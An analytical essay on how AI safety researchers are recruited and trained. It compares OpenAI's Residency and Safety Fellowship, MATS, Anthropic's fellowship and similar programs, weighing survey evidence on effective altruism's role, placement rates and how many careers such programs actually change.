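In OpenAI's recorded discussion *Alternative Paths to Becoming a Research Scientist* (2024), Christina Kim, a 2021 scholar who now works at OpenAI, says she thinks the company dropped the Scholars program partly because scholars worked on their own projects and were somewhat isolated. Residents, by contrast, often join a project that a research team has already started.

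Jackie Hehir, who ran the Residency, described it in an August 2024 information session that OpenAI (2025) later published. She was looking for people from fields such as applied mathematics, physics, neuroscience and chemistry who wanted to move into AI but didn't know how. OpenAI required no degree, and Hehir recalled hiring professional poker players because they were good at statistics and math. But applicants had to pass difficult math and coding tests. She said the technical bar was as high as for permanent staff, except that OpenAI didn't expect residents to know much machine learning yet.

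Residents are employees, so they get health insurance and a retirement plan as well as a salary. Hehir gave the salary as $210,000 a year, which comes to about $105,000 for the six months, as Lazarus (2025) reported for Fortune in *OpenAI is betting millions on building AI talent from the ground up*. By December 2025, the salary had risen to $18,300 a month (about $220,000 a year) plus equity, according to OpenAI's *Residency 2026* (2025). That salary is roughly a tenth more than Anthropic pays its fellows in the US. OpenAI also helps residents get visas, which Anthropic doesn't do for fellows.

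Each resident has a manager and a mentor. Brydon Eastman, a mathematician who stayed on after his residency, said the manager decides whether to offer a job. Residents can therefore ask the mentor basic questions, or how close they are to an offer, without worrying as much about how they look. In MATS, a fellow's mentor is usually the person whose recommendation matters most, so fellows may be more reluctant to admit what they don't know.

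Hehir expected OpenAI to hire a little over 30 residents in 2024, and Lazarus gave about the same number a year later. OpenAI had "a couple hundred" researchers at the time of Hehir's session. If that means about 200, one year's residents equaled about 15 percent of the research staff. The first residents started together in cohorts, but OpenAI later let people start whenever a team had room.

### How many residents stay

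OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a conversion rate for the Residency. The closest figure is Eastman's recollection that his own cohort had about a 50 percent "survival rate". In the same discussion, he called the program's conversion rate "quite high", so he may have thought his cohort did worse than others. He said the residents who got offers had focused on getting results quickly, while some of the others, especially former academics, had spent too long trying to perfect an idea.

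About three months later, Hehir said OpenAI had "a really high conversion rate". She added that it was below 100 percent and that OpenAI didn't aim for 100, because it was knowingly taking risks on people from other fields. Every resident who had received an offer by then had accepted it, so the Residency's figures avoid one ambiguity in Anthropic's, which is whether they count offers or hires.

Lazarus reported in 2025 that nearly every resident who performs well gets a full-time offer. This covers only residents who OpenAI decides have performed well, so the conversion rate for all residents could be lower. The article draws on Hehir's session, so it doesn't independently confirm what she said.

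With 30 residents a year, OpenAI would gain 15 permanent employees at a 50 percent conversion rate and 27 at 90 percent. Either would be a useful addition to a research staff of a few hundred, but these figures don't measure how many residents went to safety teams.

OpenAI has since become more cautious about promising jobs. On an earlier version of its Residency page, it told applicants that residents who performed well would receive offers as soon as they finished. In the December 2025 posting, it said only that "some Residents may be considered for full-time roles", depending on their performance and the needs of the business. The change could be routine legal caution, or OpenAI may expect fewer openings. Either way, applicants can't be sure that the high rate Hehir described in 2024 still holds.

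### Residents on safety teams

Hehir matched residents to teams partly by interest, and said some candidates were passionate about safety. When someone at the earlier discussion asked about safety jobs, Eastman said the safety and alignment teams employed both researchers and engineers and were always looking for more. A resident could end up on a safety team, but few are publicly known to have done so.

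The clearest case is Dan Mossing, who was a neuroscientist before the Residency. OpenAI's page for the program quotes him on his "leap from biology to AI". According to MATS's page *Dan Mossing*, he now leads OpenAI's interpretability team and is most interested in simple, practical methods for making models safer.

Naomi Bashkansky joined OpenAI as a resident in January 2025 and worked on alignment and model safety for about a year and a half. She left in July 2026 for a startup that is trying to turn brain activity into text, as reported in Ynetnews' *Chess prodigy leaves OpenAI to build startup turning thoughts directly into text*.

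The residency that OpenAI advertised on its Model Behavior team in 2024 is harder to classify. OpenAI said the team used alignment methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. But the resident might also design tests of "creative intelligence", build new behaviors into ChatGPT and help product teams turn prototypes into features. OpenAI wanted applicants who were familiar with product development and didn't ask for an interest in safety. The job would have taught someone skills that safety teams use, but making models safe wasn't its main stated purpose. The person who got it doesn't appear to have been named publicly.

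| Person | Program | Background | Later work at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christine McLeavey | Scholars, Fellows | Self-taught through online courses | Managed the Multimodal team |
| Jonathan Ward | Scholars, Fellows | Not given | Alignment team |
| Christina Kim | Scholars | Software engineer at startups | Applied AI, then post-training |
| Brydon Eastman | Residency | Mathematical biology | Post-training |
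| Hart Andrin | Residency | Hedge fund researcher | Frontiers team |
| Dan Mossing | Residency | Neuroscience | Leads the interpretability team |
| Naomi Bashkansky | Residency | Computer science student | Alignment and model safety, until July 2026 |

Three of these seven people went into safety work, but the seven aren't a representative sample of all trainees. OpenAI chose most of them to promote its programs, and Bashkansky is included because she turned up in a search for residents who worked on safety. Two residents are known to have worked on safety, but there may be others. OpenAI took in about 30 residents a year and doesn't seem to publish a list of them, and Hehir said that much of its research was too confidential to describe even to applicants who had signed nondisclosure agreements.

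It can also be unclear who was a resident. OpenAI's Residency page quotes Tyna Eloundou as a former resident, but in *Tyna &lt;&gt; AI* she describes a project she did as a scholar in 2021, before the Residency began. She may have done both, or OpenAI may use "resident" loosely for people from the older programs.

You can't always tell from a project whether someone worked on safety. Andrin said that *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a paper from his team, was typical of what a resident might do, though he hadn't worked on it himself. The researchers trained a model to judge whether each step in the solution to a math problem was correct, and used it to choose the best of many attempts. This makes a system better at math, but checking individual steps could also help people supervise a model's reasoning.

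Most of OpenAI's current safety staff seem to have come by other routes. MATS's *OpenAI Safety Team* lists 18 OpenAI employees as possible mentors for MATS fellows. Several have PhDs in machine learning or related fields. Others came from Google, Scale AI or the UK's AI Security Institute, and one had worked at Anthropic. None of their biographies mentions the Residency. Most of the biographies are only a few lines long, so a former resident could easily have left it out. But if the Residency were a main route to these teams, it would probably have come up at least once.

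### Links to effective altruism

The Residency was poorly suited to bringing people from effective altruism into safety work. Hehir thought it suited people who were using AI to study something else, such as a neuroscientist analyzing brain data, and she advised people whose main research was about advancing AI to apply for ordinary full-time jobs. Someone who takes the usual path through a reading course, a first project and MATS is already doing AI research by the end.

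The selection criteria don't favor effective altruists either. In its December 2025 posting, OpenAI looked for inventive engineers, startup founders, Olympiad winners, scientists from nearby fields and people "obsessed with AI". It preferred applicants who wanted to discover AI breakthroughs and their potential benefits to humanity. OpenAI didn't list safety or catastrophic risk in its criteria. Around the same time, Anthropic was asking for fellows motivated by reducing catastrophic risks.

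OpenAI's interviews covered its mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Artificial general intelligence means systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Both an effective altruist worried about AI and someone mainly excited about the technology could talk about that mission with conviction.

Bashkansky is a partial exception, because she was already involved in AI safety. She notes in *Naomi Bashkansky* that she had been technical director of a student group at Harvard, and she had also briefly held a research fellowship at Constellation. Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024) describes the group as students doing research to reduce the risks of advanced AI. Gabriel Wu, who directed the group, reached OpenAI by another route.

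The Residency did admit at least one person from the AI safety community, though that doesn't make her an effective altruist. Mossing's move from neuroscience is much closer to what Hehir described. There may be other residents like Bashkansky, but OpenAI's criteria would have selected them for their mathematics and coding, and any interest in safety would mainly have affected which team they joined.

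### The Safety Fellowship

OpenAI announced its Safety Fellowship on April 6, 2026, as a pilot for researchers, engineers and practitioners from outside the company. It runs from September 14, 2026, to February 5, 2027. OpenAI gave these priority areas:

- safety evaluation
- ethics
- robustness
- scalable mitigations, or safeguards that can be applied widely
- safety methods that preserve privacy
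- agentic oversight, or supervising AI systems that act on their own
- misuse that could cause severe harm

The list ranges from agentic oversight, which is close to the work of many MATS fellows, to privacy and ethics, which are further from what alignment researchers usually study. OpenAI also invited applications from social scientists and from specialists in cybersecurity, privacy and human-computer interaction. It said it would prioritize research ability, technical judgment and execution over particular credentials, and it required references.

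Each fellow works with OpenAI mentors and is expected to produce something substantial by the end, such as a paper, benchmark or dataset. Fellows also receive OpenAI API credits and can work either at Constellation or remotely. Many of Anthropic's fellows work at Constellation too, so fellows from the two labs can meet there and hear about jobs at both.

According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship*, OpenAI announced the fellowship on social media hours after The New Yorker published an investigation by Ronan Farrow. Farrow reported that OpenAI had dissolved two teams, one working on the alignment of superhuman AI and the other on preparing for artificial general intelligence, and had stopped listing safety among its most significant activities in its tax filings. OpenAI probably didn't create the fellowship in response to the article, since it could hardly have arranged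 mentors, a host and an application process in a few hours, but it may have timed the announcement in response. Fellows who want to stay at OpenAI could still be affected by the closures, which removed two teams they might have joined.

The fellowship suits people connected to effective altruism better than the Residency does. The movement's opportunities board advertised it in a listing called *Safety Fellowship*, which described it as a way to have a direct impact on an important cause. The listing was aimed at effective altruists, but it doesn't show how many of them applied or whether OpenAI selected any.

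OpenAI presented the Residency at its launch as a route to a permanent job. It did not suggest this when it announced the Safety Fellowship, whose stated aim was to support independent research and develop new talent. A fellow who goes on to a university or a nonprofit would therefore meet that aim just as well as one OpenAI hires.

Applications closed on May 3, and OpenAI promised to notify successful applicants by July 25. It doesn't appear to have published their names or said how many there are. The first fellowship runs until February 2027, so the program has no placements to report yet.

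## How far the recruits came through effective altruism

Whether the fellowships mainly turn EA-adjacent people into lab staff depends partly on what counts as a tie to EA. People can easily assume they do, because an EA opportunities board advertised OpenAI's Safety Fellowship and a grantmaker that also supports EA's own organizations pays for much of MATS.

Some people identify with effective altruism (EA), go to its meetings or run its groups. Kidd, who runs MATS, helped organize the EA group at the University of Queensland from 2018 to 2021. Other people have used something that EA-linked funders pay for, such as a course or a careers call, and may have no interest in the movement. Others just worry that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, which people can come to believe without ever meeting an effective altruist.

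Using a funded service is a poor test of where MATS fellows came from. MATS is such a service, so every fellow would pass.

### The 2020 and 2023 surveys

In 2023, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked 329 people what had most influenced their careers. They worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed fairly likely to, and they included lab employees, staff at technical and policy organizations, and promising people early in their careers. Each listed four main influences in their own words, and the funder's staff sorted the answers into groups. Asya Bergal, who works on the team that ran the survey, published the counts in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. These are some of them:

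| Influence | People who named it | Share of 329 |
|---|---|---|
| University groups | 82 | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 66 | 20% |
| EA conferences | 38 | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 37 | 11% |
| William MacAskill's writing | 17 | 5% |
| LessWrong | 12 | 4% |
| Redwood Research's bootcamps | 7 | 2% |
| SERI MATS | 6 | 2% |
| AGI Safety Fundamentals (online) | 5 | 2% |

Respondents could name several of these, so the shares can't be added. Somewhere between 25 and 57 percent named at least one of the top three.

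Not every entry in the table measures EA's influence. University groups have mostly focused on EA or on AI safety, and the table doesn't separate the two. MacAskill helped found EA, but Yudkowsky is the best-known writer of the rationality community, which grew up around the discussion site LessWrong and overlaps with EA. Bergal also reports that 60 percent of respondents named something her team was funding, which measures the team's reach as a grantmaker more than EA's reach as a movement.

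The survey can't show what share of lab safety staff came through EA. Open Philanthropy found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that recruit people into the field, so it would probably have missed a lab researcher who came from an ordinary PhD with no such contacts. Respondents knew that Open Philanthropy was asking, which may have made them think of its grantees. Bergal gives no separate figures for lab employees, and she warns that the answers mostly reflect influences from 2020 to 2022.

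MATS was also too new to score highly. Summer 2023 was its fourth cohort, with 60 fellows, according to *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (Rocket, Gil and colleagues, 2023). About 157 people went through the first four cohorts, so fewer than 100 had taken part before that summer. University groups and 80,000 Hours, by contrast, had been reaching people for years.

Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that Open Philanthropy had run a similar survey in autumn 2020, with 217 respondents. Most were involved or interested in longtermist work, which aims to protect the long-run future. The influences that did well on several measures were 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, EA groups, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and the writings of Yudkowsky and the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer. Of the credit respondents gave to EA groups, 65 to 75 percent went to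 university groups, and 40 to 55 percent went to just four groups, at Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard.

EA's strong showing in 2020 is largely due to who took part. The survey was by invitation, and most invitations went to people Open Philanthropy or its advisers already knew and thought likely to do a lot of good. Open Philanthropy found that its respondents were much more engaged with EA than people who answered the general EA survey that year, and attributed this to its selection process. Rose adds that the results mostly describe success stories, so they provide little information about people who encountered EA and were put off.

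The median respondent to the 2020 survey first encountered EA or related ideas at age 20, in about 2015. Open Philanthropy estimated that people came to its advisers' attention two to four years later, on average. Another person, such as a friend or relative, played some part in 36 percent of first encounters.

Together, the two surveys suggest that people first became interested in the problem through groups, books and websites, often at university, and joined research programs later. Career surveys tend to favor the early steps, because people can credit a student group with everything that followed. A fellowship that gave an interested student the skills to be hired by a lab might rank fourth on that person's list, or not appear at all. The gap between 25 percent and 2 percent therefore doesn't show that student groups did more than MATS to produce lab staff.

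### Neel Nanda and Gabriel Wu

Bergal also asked several people how they got into their current work. Two of them work at frontier labs, and neither mentions having been a MATS fellow.

Nanda discovered LessWrong and EA at 14 through Yudkowsky's *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*. At 17 or 18 he attended ESPR, a summer program where he picked up ideas about ambition and clear thinking and met people in the community. At Cambridge he made friends through the EA group and began to feel he should perhaps do something about these problems in his career. But he still expected to go into finance, and AI safety seemed weird and vague to him.

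A call with 80,000 Hours in his second year convinced him that he had been too perfectionist about the decision, and that he could try AI safety without being sure he wanted to do it for life. The call also led to introductions to people in the field, including some he already knew but had never approached about it.

The DeepMind internship was the most valuable of the three he did after graduating, because it taught him real skills and made safety research feel like a possible career. He took the job at Anthropic, where Chris Olah became his mentor and he found that interpretability suited him. He says he was almost bound to stay in the field from then on.

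Effective altruism helped bring Nanda into AI safety. He came across the ideas through the community, made friends there and got career advice from one of its organizations. But he learned the work in internships and then on the job, and MATS did not yet exist.

Wu started at Harvard with a copy of *The Precipice*, a book on threats to humanity's survival by Toby Ord, another founder of EA. Harvard had no formal AI safety team then, only the dining-hall discussion group that he joined. He went to a long workshop in Orinda, California, and the following winter to REMIX, Redwood Research's interpretability bootcamp. He met the people at Constellation through REMIX, then applied for an internship at Redwood. He later applied to labs, and several people persuaded him to join OpenAI.

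Wu gives much of the credit to students in the Harvard group, who believed in him and kept reminding him to apply for things. He thinks he would have been much less likely to do REMIX without them. Bergal's team funds both student groups and Constellation, so Wu probably benefited from its money more than once. He was clearly concerned about AI risk, but his account doesn't show whether he ever thought of himself as an effective altruist.

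Bergal says she cherry-picked her examples to some extent, and she chose people whose work she considers important. The examples can't show how many students joined the same groups and went into finance.

Older interviews from a project at Nonlinear show a similar pattern. All eleven AI safety researchers interviewed were at least familiar with EA or the rationality community, and most were active in one of them. William Saunders read EA and rationalist writing at college, then went on to Google, a summer program at MIRI and an internship at FHI before joining OpenAI's alignment team.

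Ethan Perez, then finishing his PhD, was another of the eleven. He had been looking for a useful way to apply his computer science when he found that 80,000 Hours suggested machine learning research, and he became more interested in safety during his PhD. The eleven were not a random sample, but at least one of the people now choosing fellows got into the field partly through EA's careers advice.

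People who did go through MATS also describe encountering AI safety or effective altruism first. Marius Hobbhahn received a copy of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in his first week of university in 2015 and joined MATS more than seven years later. Adam Kaufman joined a reading group run by the Harvard AI Safety Team, met Redwood's Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, applied to MATS and stayed on at Redwood. Kidd, who took part in the MATS pilot himself, ranked his university's EA group first among seven influences on his career and the MATS research phase last.

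None of these three went to a frontier lab, so their cases don't show how MATS's lab hires got there. But all three already cared about AI risk when they applied, and MATS gave them time, colleagues and a chance to do research.

### Whom MATS recruited

In 2023, MATS wrote that its scholars "generally come from AI safety and EA communities". It was responding to critics who feared that training programs would produce capabilities researchers, and it cited its selection of applicants as a safeguard. MATS recruited mainly through word of mouth, AI safety Slack workspaces, job boards run by AGI Safety Fundamentals and 80,000 Hours, LessWrong and the EA Forum. A program that advertises in those places will attract many applicants with EA ties.

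MATS supported its statement with 381 answers to the question "How did you hear about us?" on an interest form for summer 2023. The respondents were curious about the program, and mentors later chose only some of them. Someone can also find a job listing on the EA Forum without being an effective altruist. The statement is good evidence that MATS recruited heavily through EA networks, but it doesn't give the share of fellows who were effective altruists.

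MATS also selected for concern about AI. Applicants needed the background knowledge of someone who had taken AGI Safety Fundamentals, and MATS wanted them to be strongly motivated to reduce catastrophic risk. It set the stipend well below what its median fellow could earn in an industry internship, to discourage people who mainly wanted to start a career in AI.

The median MATS fellow was a master's or PhD student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics. MATS believed that most fellows would have worked in AI anyway. If so, the program mostly gave technically trained people who already knew about AI safety a way to work on it, rather than turning people from unrelated EA causes, such as global health, into engineers.

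The selection data for summer 2026 also suggest that MATS looks for shared concern more than community membership. MATS asked applicants to put a set of AI risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how closely it matched a reference order. Mentors wanted 15.1 percent of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8 percent of those in the bottom fifth, according to *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?*, another part of the unsigned analysis of MATS's selection process.

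The score's AUC was 0.65, where 0.5 is no better than chance. The number of types of AI safety activity that applicants had taken part in, such as courses and research programs, had an AUC of only 0.53. The length of their involvement had an AUC of 0.60, not far behind the risk ranking, though the analyst dismisses it as a weak predictor too.

An effective altruist who has read a lot about AI risk would probably do well on the ranking question, but so would anyone else who had taken a reading course. People with EA ties may also benefit from personal contacts. Mentors more often chose applicants with references from AI safety organizations, and student groups and retreats are places to meet the people who write those references.

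A fault in the form swapped the follow-up questions on courses and research programs, so the same data can't reliably show which ones an applicant had come through unless the applicant selected both.

### More direct routes since 2023

Bergal has the impression that newcomers have more often come to AI safety directly since 2023. She gives no figures, but her job involves funding the groups and courses where newcomers start.

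The known sources of MATS applicants fit her view. MATS broadened its advertising for summer 2023 with a Twitter post and a mention on Rob Miles's YouTube and TikTok channels, but these brought in few applicants at first. In a later round, posts on X (formerly Twitter) were the second-largest source of applicants, after personal recommendations. AI Safety Fundamentals courses, LessWrong, 80,000 Hours and AI safety student groups followed, in that order. EA groups and the EA Forum were not among the main sources, although some of the personal recommendations may have come from friends in EA.

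According to *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications to MATS rose from 878 for cohort 7.0 to 2,210 for cohort 10.0. The increase doesn't show where the additional applicants came from, but a program with more than 2,000 applicants is less likely to depend on a few student clubs.

The age of MATS fellows is weak evidence against the importance of EA student clubs, because people can join a club at 20 and apply to MATS at 25. The 2020 survey found this kind of delay. Only about 20 percent of fellows in roughly four MATS programs were undergraduates, and about half of those accepted tend to be working professionals, but the older fellows may have first heard of AI risk as students.

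People who come to AI safety directly may still have been recruited. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* puts the number of people working full-time to reduce risks from advanced AI at a few dozen in 2017 and over a thousand by 2025. It attributes some of the growth to public interest in AI and much of it to active recruiting and training. 80,000 Hours does such recruiting itself, so it may overrate the effect, but funding for the newer routes often comes from the same source. Bergal's team now wants to fund large events for newcomers that resemble EA's conferences but deal only with AI risk, so someone could enter the field that way without ever coming across EA.

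The labs' own programs reach even further beyond effective altruism. University careers pages advertise Anthropic's fellowship, and OpenAI built its Residency for scientists from other fields, so applicants can find either program without any contact with EA.

There doesn't appear to be a public count of how many MATS or Anthropic fellows identify with EA, though one would be easy to produce. In 2020, Open Philanthropy asked survey respondents to rate their engagement with EA from 1 to 5, using the wording of the movement's general survey so that it could compare the two groups. MATS could ask each cohort the same question and report the answers separately for fellows who later join a lab.

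## Comparing what the programs teach, screen for and add

A program may have changed its recruits' careers a lot or hardly at all, regardless of where they first heard of AI safety. The published results of the three main programs don't show which, and each program counts something different.

| | MATS | Anthropic Fellows Program | OpenAI Residency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer during the placement | None; MATS pays a stipend | None; Anthropic funds a stipend | OpenAI |
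| Length | 12 weeks, often followed by 6–12 months | 4 months, with a possible extension | 6 months |
| Who selects | MATS screens, then mentors choose | Anthropic, with Constellation managing applications and interviews | OpenAI |
| Published outcome | About 80% | Over 35% | No overall rate; nearly all who perform well get an offer |
| What the outcome counts | Pre-2025 alumni working in AI safety or security anywhere | Fellows from past cohorts who joined Anthropic to work full-time on safety | Offers of any full-time job at OpenAI |

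The OpenAI outcome comes from Lazarus and leaves out residents who performed poorly. Four other programs publish placement results of their own:

- Astra is a five-month fellowship in Berkeley. Over 80 percent of its first cohort now work full-time in AI safety, according to Constellation's *Astra Fellowship*.
- LASR Labs has teams of three or four write a paper over 13 weeks in London, and says 90 percent of its alumni went on to work in AI safety or security.
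- ARENA, the London bootcamp, reported that six of the 26 people who finished its May–June 2026 course had a full-time safety job lined up.
- SPAR offered more than 130 part-time, remote projects in spring 2026. Kairos, the nonprofit that runs it, found about 80 people in full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after any of its programs, which also include workshops and support for student groups.

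LASR gives no date or number of alumni for its figure, and "gone on to work" could include people who have since left the field. The jobs it covers range from OpenAI's dangerous capabilities evaluations team to Coefficient Giving. Kairos gives a count of 80 people rather than a rate. SPAR alone expects to accept well over 500 participants in its latest round, so the share who get such jobs is probably small, as one would expect of a part-time program for beginners. Kairos also counted only people at organizations it considers committed to the mission, and it doesn't say whether a frontier lab's safety team qualifies.

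All six ARENA participants with job offers had them before the course began, so ARENA could accurately advertise a 23 percent placement rate even though the course caused none of those offers. In an earlier cohort, most of the eight people with confirmed offers also had them when they arrived. To its credit, ARENA disclosed this, while most programs publish a placement rate without saying who already had a job.

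### Four ways a program can lead to a job

A program can teach people to do work they couldn't do before, show employers what they could already do, or introduce them to people who are hiring. It can also admit people who would have got the job anyway, in which case it only adds its name to their résumés.

One placement often involves several of these. Aryan Bhatt says his Astra mentor, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, taught him a lot about doing good research. Shlegeris also got to know him and see his work. Bhatt later joined Redwood and now runs a team there. Constellation says it expects many Astra fellows to join organizations that take part in the program, so introductions are part of the design.

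ARENA mainly teaches. Participants in the 2026 course rated their competence at testing language models at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 7.3 after it. For reinforcement learning, the rating rose from 3.0 to 6.0. These are self-ratings rather than test results, but participants very likely learned something in five weeks of full-time study. They estimated that learning the whole curriculum alone would have taken 9.6 weeks. One participant thought this comparison missed the point, because without the course's structure and motivation the learning might not have happened at all.

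OpenAI puts more weight on finding people. In its 2026 Residency listing, which Opportunity Desk (2025) reposted, it said the goal was "to build a talent discovery engine" for people who learn quickly and think originally. Residents learn on the job, but only after passing technical tests about as hard as those for permanent staff.

MATS is somewhere in between. It wrote in 2024 that the skills a safety researcher needs usually take years to develop, so a ten-week program depends heavily on choosing the right people. MATS found that picking applicants who were already 90 percent of the way there was more reliable than training even a very fast learner from scratch. If so, many MATS fellows were close to employable before they arrived, though gaining the last 10 percent may still be what gets them hired.

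### What alumni credit

Of the 106 people in the analysis of MATS's 2025 alumni survey, 32 credited the program with improving their research or technical skills. Thirty named a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections, 21 a reference from their mentor and 13 one-to-one support from MATS staff. These counts add up to 120, so people could evidently choose more than one answer.

Alumni named skills more often than anything else, with 32 mentions. Contrary to its own counts, the unsigned analysis of these answers concludes that connections and résumés "dominate the list" and that alumni named skills less often. That conclusion is defensible only if one combines résumés, connections and references, which total 75 mentions, but doing so compares three answers with one and counts some people more than once.

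Skills were also the most common answer in the 2024 survey, which asked MATS alumni who had got past a first interview how the program had helped them in the hiring process. Forty-nine percent said it had increased their skills, and 38 percent said it had given them something on their record that an employer could easily recognize. Only 8 percent, or about three people, said MATS hadn't contributed.

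When MATS asked more generally what had been valuable, 82 percent of all respondents called their peers the most valuable part of the program or a significant part of its value, and 72 percent said this of mentorship. About 63 percent had met a research collaborator. Fellows can't easily get that from studying alone, and it helps with both skills and connections, because people learn from their collaborators and also hear about jobs from them.

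A few alumni thought they had missed other learning by attending MATS. A former machine learning engineer said they would plausibly have improved more as an engineer by staying in their old job, where the technical problems were harder. Another said they would probably have spent the time learning to code better. A comparison between attending a program and not attending has to account for this missed learning, since people who don't do a fellowship usually gain experience some other way.

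Self-reports are better evidence about teaching than about hiring. Fellows know roughly what they learned, but they seldom find out what a mentor told a colleague about them, or whether they would have received the same offer without that conversation. Alumni may therefore underestimate how much references helped them.

### What safety teams want and what fellows lack

In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders at labs, nonprofits, think tanks and government bodies. It concluded that the dominant hiring signal was having worked with a candidate directly, or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague who had. Interviewees gave this more weight than credentials, interviews or even publications.

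Supervisors are scarce. A senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors well, so teams look for people who will need little help, and a bad hire uses up time they can't spare. Ordinary academic references didn't help much, because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

In an earlier round of interviews, in 2024, people at the labs most wanted researchers who could run experiments quickly. Their safety teams had long backlogs of experiments and of questions they hadn't yet turned into experiments. The teams also needed strong software engineers, because weaker ones tend to get lost in a lab's enormous codebase.

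By late 2025, organizations still wanted fast experimenters but expected AI to take over much of that work within a few years. They increasingly valued research taste, which MATS calls perhaps the hardest skill to cultivate. Interviewees also found that senior engineers used AI coding tools much better than junior ones, who often accepted bad code without noticing. This is awkward for fellowships because running experiments is the skill newcomers can learn fastest, and AI is making it less valuable.

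Fellows were also weak at navigating a large production codebase, quickly understanding existing infrastructure and coordinating work across teams. OpenAI's residents can practice all of these inside the company, while Anthropic and MATS fellows mostly work outside the labs' internal systems.

That gap matters most for jobs that put safety methods into products, where a change has to reduce harmful outputs without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. MATS found that labs rely heavily on their existing engineers for these jobs. A fellowship is therefore a better route to a research job on a safety team than to an implementation job.

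The interviewees disagreed about how long a placement should be. Some thought three months too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision. Others wanted four-week work trials, which would let them assess four or five times as many people, though the trials would produce less research. An employer who would accept less research to assess more people mainly wants to find good candidates, not to have someone train them. MATS's extension suits employers who want to observe candidates for longer.

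MATS had a stake in these findings, since the explanation for why hiring is so hard is also an argument for fellowships. It also chose which organizations to interview, and it reported impressions instead of counts, so we can't tell how many interviewees worked at labs. Still, the emphasis on references fits how MATS mentors choose fellows.

### How many careers a program changes

Suppose a lab runs a fellowship for 100 people and hires 35 of them. If it would have hired 15 of those 35 without the fellowship, the program changed 20 careers:

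35 hired − 15 hired anyway = 20

The conversion rate is 35 percent, but 15 percent of fellows would have been hired without the fellowship, so the program's effect is only 20 percentage points. The lab knows the conversion rate, but nobody can observe how many fellows would have been hired anyway, because the same person can't both do the fellowship and skip it.

Programs usually estimate what they add by asking participants what they would have done otherwise. When MATS asked its fellows in winter 2023–24 what they might have done without the program, 24 percent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 21 percent said a job at a technology company outside alignment. Independent alignment research with a mentor and taking classes were each named by 13 percent. Because fellows could give more than one answer, the share who thought they might have done independent alignment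 research anyway is between 24 and 37 percent. MATS may have improved these fellows' work or sped up their careers without bringing them into the field. Fellows who would otherwise have worked at technology companies outside alignment are clearer cases of a changed career, if they stayed in the field.

When a 2022 reading course on AI alignment began, 18 of its participants were working roughly full-time on AI safety. That number later rose to 123. The organizers compared participants' earlier career plans with their answers to a 2024 survey and estimated that 20 of the 105 who moved into safety work, or 19 percent, would not have been in the field without the course. They thought the course had helped the other 85 find opportunities sooner.

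A fellowship could have a larger effect than a reading course because it gives people months of supervised research and a reference, or a smaller one because it admits people who are further along. The estimate is useful mainly as a warning about how far the two numbers can diverge, even when the organizers do the calculation.

How much a program adds also depends on timing. If a fellow would have reached the same job a year later without the program, it has added one year of work. That year may be worth a lot in a field where people expect AI to change quickly, but it shouldn't count as a whole career.

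### When the lab has a fixed number of jobs

In the example, the lab hired 35 fellows instead of 15. Suppose it had exactly 35 openings either way. Without the fellowship, it would have filled the other 20 with people from outside the program. The fellowship changed the careers of 20 fellows and of the 20 candidates they displaced, but the lab's safety teams are no larger than they would have been without it.

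The lab may still be better off if the fellows are better researchers. If 12 of the displaced candidates take safety jobs elsewhere that would have stayed empty, and the other eight leave the field, the wider field gains 12 people, not 20. The gain is smaller if those 12 displace other candidates in turn.

The interviews contain evidence both ways. Some larger organizations had the capacity to take on more people, but headcount limits prevented it, so their openings were fixed. Others didn't have enough people to supervise new hires. An organization that won't hire a junior who needs close attention might create a job for one who doesn't, so a program that makes people more independent could increase the number of jobs. It could also ease the shortage of supervisors later, when its alumni become supervisors. Displacement is probably substantial for junior jobs at a lab with a fixed headcount,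 and smaller where a team can't find anyone good enough.

### Counting one person several times

People often go through more than one program. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* found that 139 of 647 alumni, or 21.5 percent, had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before the fellowship that put them in the sample, and 72 had done one after. Those add up to 152, so at least 13 people did both, which means they went through at least three programs. The true figures are probably higher, because people are less likely to list junior programs on LinkedIn. The links the paper found between programs include 13 between MATS and SPAR and seven between MATS and ARENA.

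When someone attends more than one program, each can count that person's later job among its results. Naomi Bashkansky held a research fellowship at Constellation before her OpenAI residency, so both organizations could have claimed her later work on OpenAI's safety teams. Both MATS and ARENA could likewise count any later safety job held by an anonymous respondent to MATS's 2024 survey, who attended ARENA after MATS and wished they had done ARENA first.

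Programs also count an alumnus's admission to another program as a success. When ARENA advertised its seventh course, it listed alumni who had become MATS scholars or joined LASR Labs alongside those who had become engineers at safety organizations. Moving on to MATS is a reasonable sign of progress, but adding ARENA's successes to those of MATS and LASR would count some people two or three times.

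Two programs can also list the same mentor. Constellation lists two OpenAI researchers and one from Anthropic among Astra's mentors, but notes that they take part through their own companies' fellowships, which Constellation helps run. Adding up the names on each program's page would therefore overstate how many lab researchers are available as mentors.

Even accurate estimates of each program's effect can't simply be added together. If someone needed both ARENA and MATS to get a lab job, each program made the difference, so the total counts two changed careers for one person. If either program would have been enough, removing just one would have changed nothing, so each gets zero credit, even though the person would not have got the job without at least one of them.

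Kairos argues that its programs produced much of its result, partly because many of the 80 people had not dealt with any other AI safety program. That reduces double counting but doesn't show what they would have done otherwise, since someone who found SPAR might have found BlueDot's courses instead. Kairos is also testing Talent Commons, a shared database of participants and applicants who consent to be in it. If enough programs join, it could at least show how many different people the programs' separate totals include.

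### Following the applicants who just missed out

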